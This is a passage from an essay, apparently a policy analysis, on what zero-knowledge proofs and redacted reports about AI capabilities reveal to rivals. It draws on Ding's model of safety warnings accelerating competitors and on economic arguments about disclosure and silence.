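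Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, though he would have liked fewer and especially regrets losing the analysis of what might slow progress down. He wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Congress would be a second reader with different interests from METR, which depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. Anthropic could also give the public delayed access with little disadvantage to itself. It could commit to the redacted passages and the data behind them, have METR sign the hash, and open the commitment in two or three years, when the details would be of little use to a competitor.

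## What does a proved claim still give away?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a claim but not the claim itself. Everyone who checks the proof learns that the claim is true and can work out whatever follows from it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* gives an example in which a buyer works out the seller's cost from the price. If customers' valuations of a product are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the most profitable price is halfway between the seller's cost and $100, so a price of $70 reveals a cost of $40. No cryptography can prevent this once the buyer knows the price.

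A rival who sees a valid proof that the secret model scores at least 70 on the pathogen test learns that such a model is possible and that somebody has built one. A rival whose own best model scores 55 also learns that it is behind.

### News that something is possible

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter from the early Cold War, Wiener argued that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that one could be built. He thought a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it, and he expected other countries to build a bomb within a few years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States, though its spies had told it far more than that a bomb was possible. Gidney's complaint about Google's secret circuit was much like Wiener's argument.

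In a more recent case, researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company then set its AI agents to work on all the open ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." About 88 hours later, the agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this took roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

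The rumour was partly wrong, because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which carries no prize. The case is also weak support for Wiener's "halfway", because OpenAI had just trained a much stronger model and gives this as another reason for trying. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI knew more about his approach than the rumour revealed, and OpenAI says it did not. But the case shows that even unproved news of a rival's success can quickly redirect a lot of computing.

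OpenAI would have learned more from a zero-knowledge proof of the Navier–Stokes result than it could from a rumour. The official problem has four versions, two in which the fluid always stays smooth and two in which it can break down. OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to the two possibilities. The prover has to state the theorem, so a rival would have known immediately which possibility to drop. But a precise statement of what Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved would also have corrected the rumour, and OpenAI might then have left the prize problems alone.

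Redacted reports give away information in a similar way. For example, rivals could tell from METR's redacted report on Anthropic that the missing details were worth finding.

### Ding's model of warnings and rivals

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses the choice facing a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Its opening example is the Mythos announcement. The laboratory can stay silent or issue a public warning so that defenders take precautions. A rival sees whether there is a warning, then decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up, for example by bringing forward a training run.

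In the model, a warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't directly reveal anything about the laboratory's research. However, advanced laboratories make dangerous findings more often, so the rival can infer from a warning that the laboratory is more likely to be advanced. A laboratory is advanced if it has passed a milestone but the rival can still catch up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
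|---|---|---|
| q | Share of laboratories with a dangerous finding that are advanced | 0.6 |
| u | The rival's break-even point: it gains by speeding up if the chance that the laboratory is advanced exceeds u | 0.4 |
| K_H | An advanced laboratory's loss if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| K_L | Any other laboratory's loss if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| b | The laboratory's benefit from warning, through fewer accidents and any reward | 1.4 |
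| k | The cost of preparing the warning, such as independent checks | Anywhere from 0 to 5, all equally likely |

Suppose 1,000 laboratories have a dangerous finding and 600 of them are advanced. If the rival never sped up, every laboratory with a cost below 1.4 would warn. That would be 168 advanced laboratories and 112 others, so 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced ones and the rival would gain by speeding up. If the rival always sped up, no advanced laboratory would warn, because the loss of 2 is more than the benefit of 1.4. Only 32 of the others would warn, so the rival would be speeding up to catch laboratories that weren't ahead.

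The stable outcome is in between, with the rival speeding up after some warnings. Ding calculates how often from a threshold:

K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

If the benefit of warning is 2.8 or more, the rival speeds up after every warning. Below that, the probability is the benefit divided by the threshold. Here it is 1.4 / 2.8, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. (If q were no greater than u, it would never speed up.)

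An advanced laboratory now expects to lose 1 by warning, and any other laboratory expects to lose 0.5. Advanced laboratories therefore warn only if their cost is below 0.4, and the others only if it is below 0.9. At a cost of 0.6, a less advanced laboratory warns and an advanced one stays silent, even if both have the same evidence. 48 advanced laboratories and 72 others warn, so exactly 40 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which is the rival's break-even point.

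A government might subsidize warnings, or let laboratories warn defenders through a confidential channel that the rival can't see. The table applies Ding's formulas to both. The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, so its benefit is 1.2 instead of 1.4.

| | Public warnings only | With a subsidy of 0.7 | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn publicly | 48 | 72 | 69 |
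| Others that warn publicly | 72 | 108 | 104 |
| Confidential warnings | – | – | 75 |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Number of times the rival speeds up | 60 | 135 | 17 |

The subsidy increases warnings by 50 per cent but more than doubles the number of times the rival speeds up. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 40 per cent, so a regulator looking only at the warnings would miss the problem. The confidential channel more than doubles the total number of warnings and makes the rival speed up much less. All the confidential warnings come from advanced laboratories, which have the most to lose from publicity.

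Ding also shows that if a laboratory's only reward for issuing warnings is fewer accidents, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, even though they sometimes make the rival speed up. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it has no reason to issue a warning that makes one more likely. With a subsidy, it might issue such a warning for the money. A small subsidy can still reduce the risk by encouraging more warnings, but a large one can increase it.

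These results assume that there is one rival, which makes one decision, and that the confidential channel never leaks. They also assume that an advanced laboratory has more to lose from pursuit and that its lead is small enough for the rival to close. If the rival couldn't close the lead, the news would discourage it instead. Ding shows that subsidies still increase both warnings and pursuit when rivals have different costs, though the share of warnings from advanced laboratories then rises slightly. The model hasn't been tested on data, and Ding says that public records can't show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

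A proof of a high test score reveals the laboratory's progress more directly than Ding's warnings do, so a rival would probably react more strongly to the proof.

### Silence as bad news

In Ding's model, a laboratory that stays silent about a danger is more likely to be advanced. In an older economic argument, by contrast, sellers who stay silent about the quality of their goods are more likely to be selling poor ones.

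Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie on the label, but can leave it vague or blank. A buyer should assume that a box with a blank label is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so.

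Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Economists call this unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the firm with the best news discloses it, which makes the remaining firms look worse. The firm with the next-best news then discloses too, and so on.

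A range proof offers little secrecy if the laboratory chooses the threshold to impress people. Readers can reasonably take "at least 70" to mean 70, since a laboratory with a score of 83 could have proved 83. The same reasoning applies to upper limits. When Anthropic said publicly that its speed-up was not yet a factor of two, a sceptical reader might have guessed that its private estimate was just below two, as Brinsa describes. That guess would have been less reliable if Anthropic had chosen the number two only because its policy used it.

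Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a laboratory with ten scores proves only its best three, 91, 88 and 84, readers should assume the other seven are 84 or lower.

### Is refusal a confession?

In 2026 a writer on an online forum applied similar reasoning to companies and governments. The writer argued that refusing a method of checking amounts to a confession if the method reveals nothing that the organisation has a good reason to hide. One example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after spending billions of dollars of its customers' deposits. FTX had not used Merkle trees to show that it held its customers' money, as exchanges such as Kraken had. The writer accepted that suitable methods often don't exist yet, but would treat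 a refusal to help build them as a warning sign.

FTX is weaker evidence than it looks, because many exchanges that didn't collapse hadn't published such a proof either. A commenter also pointed out that account balances are unusually easy to prove. Another of the writer's examples, showing that a cloud company hasn't trained AI on its customers' data, would involve far more data.

The economists' argument depends on proof being almost free. Suppose laboratories' scores range evenly from 0 to 100, customers pay in proportion to the score they expect, and a proof costs as much as 20 points are worth. Laboratories that score below 40 then stay silent, and customers correctly assume that their scores average 20. A laboratory that scores exactly 40 gains nothing from a proof, because 40 − 20 leaves it with the same 20 it would get by staying silent. Customers can therefore infer from silence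 only that a score is below 40, not that it is zero. The computing for a short test may be cheap, but the laboratory may lose much more money because of what rivals learn from the claim.

Grossman also assumes that buyers know the seller has the information. Suppose proof is free but half of all laboratories have never run the test, and customers can't tell which. Laboratories that scored below about 41 can then withhold their scores and pass as untested. Milgrom acknowledges that his result requires the buyer to be able to detect when the seller is withholding something. Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI laboratory has run.

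People don't always volunteer proof, even when it is easy to provide. From 1998, Los Angeles required restaurants to display their hygiene grades, including those with an A, which had good reason to do so voluntarily. A good restaurant may hold back because it doesn't want to look as if it needs to prove that its kitchen is clean. A leading laboratory might avoid proving a modest score for the same reason.

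Silence is also hard to interpret when audiences want different things, which is one of the situations in which the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests silence may be safest. Customers want a capable model, while a regulator may be relieved by a low score on the pathogen test. Silence is also hard to interpret when the claim can't be proved. Even an honest laboratory can't prove that no prompt will make its model help with a weapon.

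A laboratory's refusal to prove a claim is most suspicious when the proof is easy to produce, competitors routinely provide it and rivals would learn nothing useful from the claim. Proving that customers are getting the model that the laboratory tested could eventually meet all three conditions, but proving a dangerous capability meets none of them today.

### Choosing what to prove

The laboratory with the pathogen test should first decide who needs to know. If only the regulator does, an interactive proof like the one for map colouring is better than a zk-SNARK, because its record convinces nobody else. The regulator can still tell people, though. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* recounts how Goethe left the secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer, who told the publisher, so the publisher could offer exactly that much. Defenders may also reveal a warning by acting on it, since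 a sudden rush to replace some software suggests that somebody has found a flaw in it.

The regulator should choose the threshold before the test, at the score that would change its decision. If it would order precautions at 50, proof that the model scored at least 90 adds little for the regulator but reveals a lot to a rival. Fixing the threshold in advance also keeps readers from mistaking it for the laboratory's exact score, provided the laboratory doesn't then answer questions about other thresholds. The rest of the statement can be vague where precision doesn't help. Google's proof stated exact limits on qubits and gates, which gave outsiders figures to beat. Rounder limits would probably have been just as persuasive to people who needed to replace their cryptography.

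Rivals can also learn from a proof's timing. If it appears a week after a training run, they can infer which run succeeded. If the laboratory reports every three months whatever the result, they learn little from the date of a report or the silence between reports. But if public reports were compulsory, the advanced laboratories that now stay silent would have to report too. In the example from Ding's model, 60 per cent of reports would then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would speed up after every report. Regular reports should therefore go to the regulator in confidence, and a public proof can wait until defenders have taken precautions.
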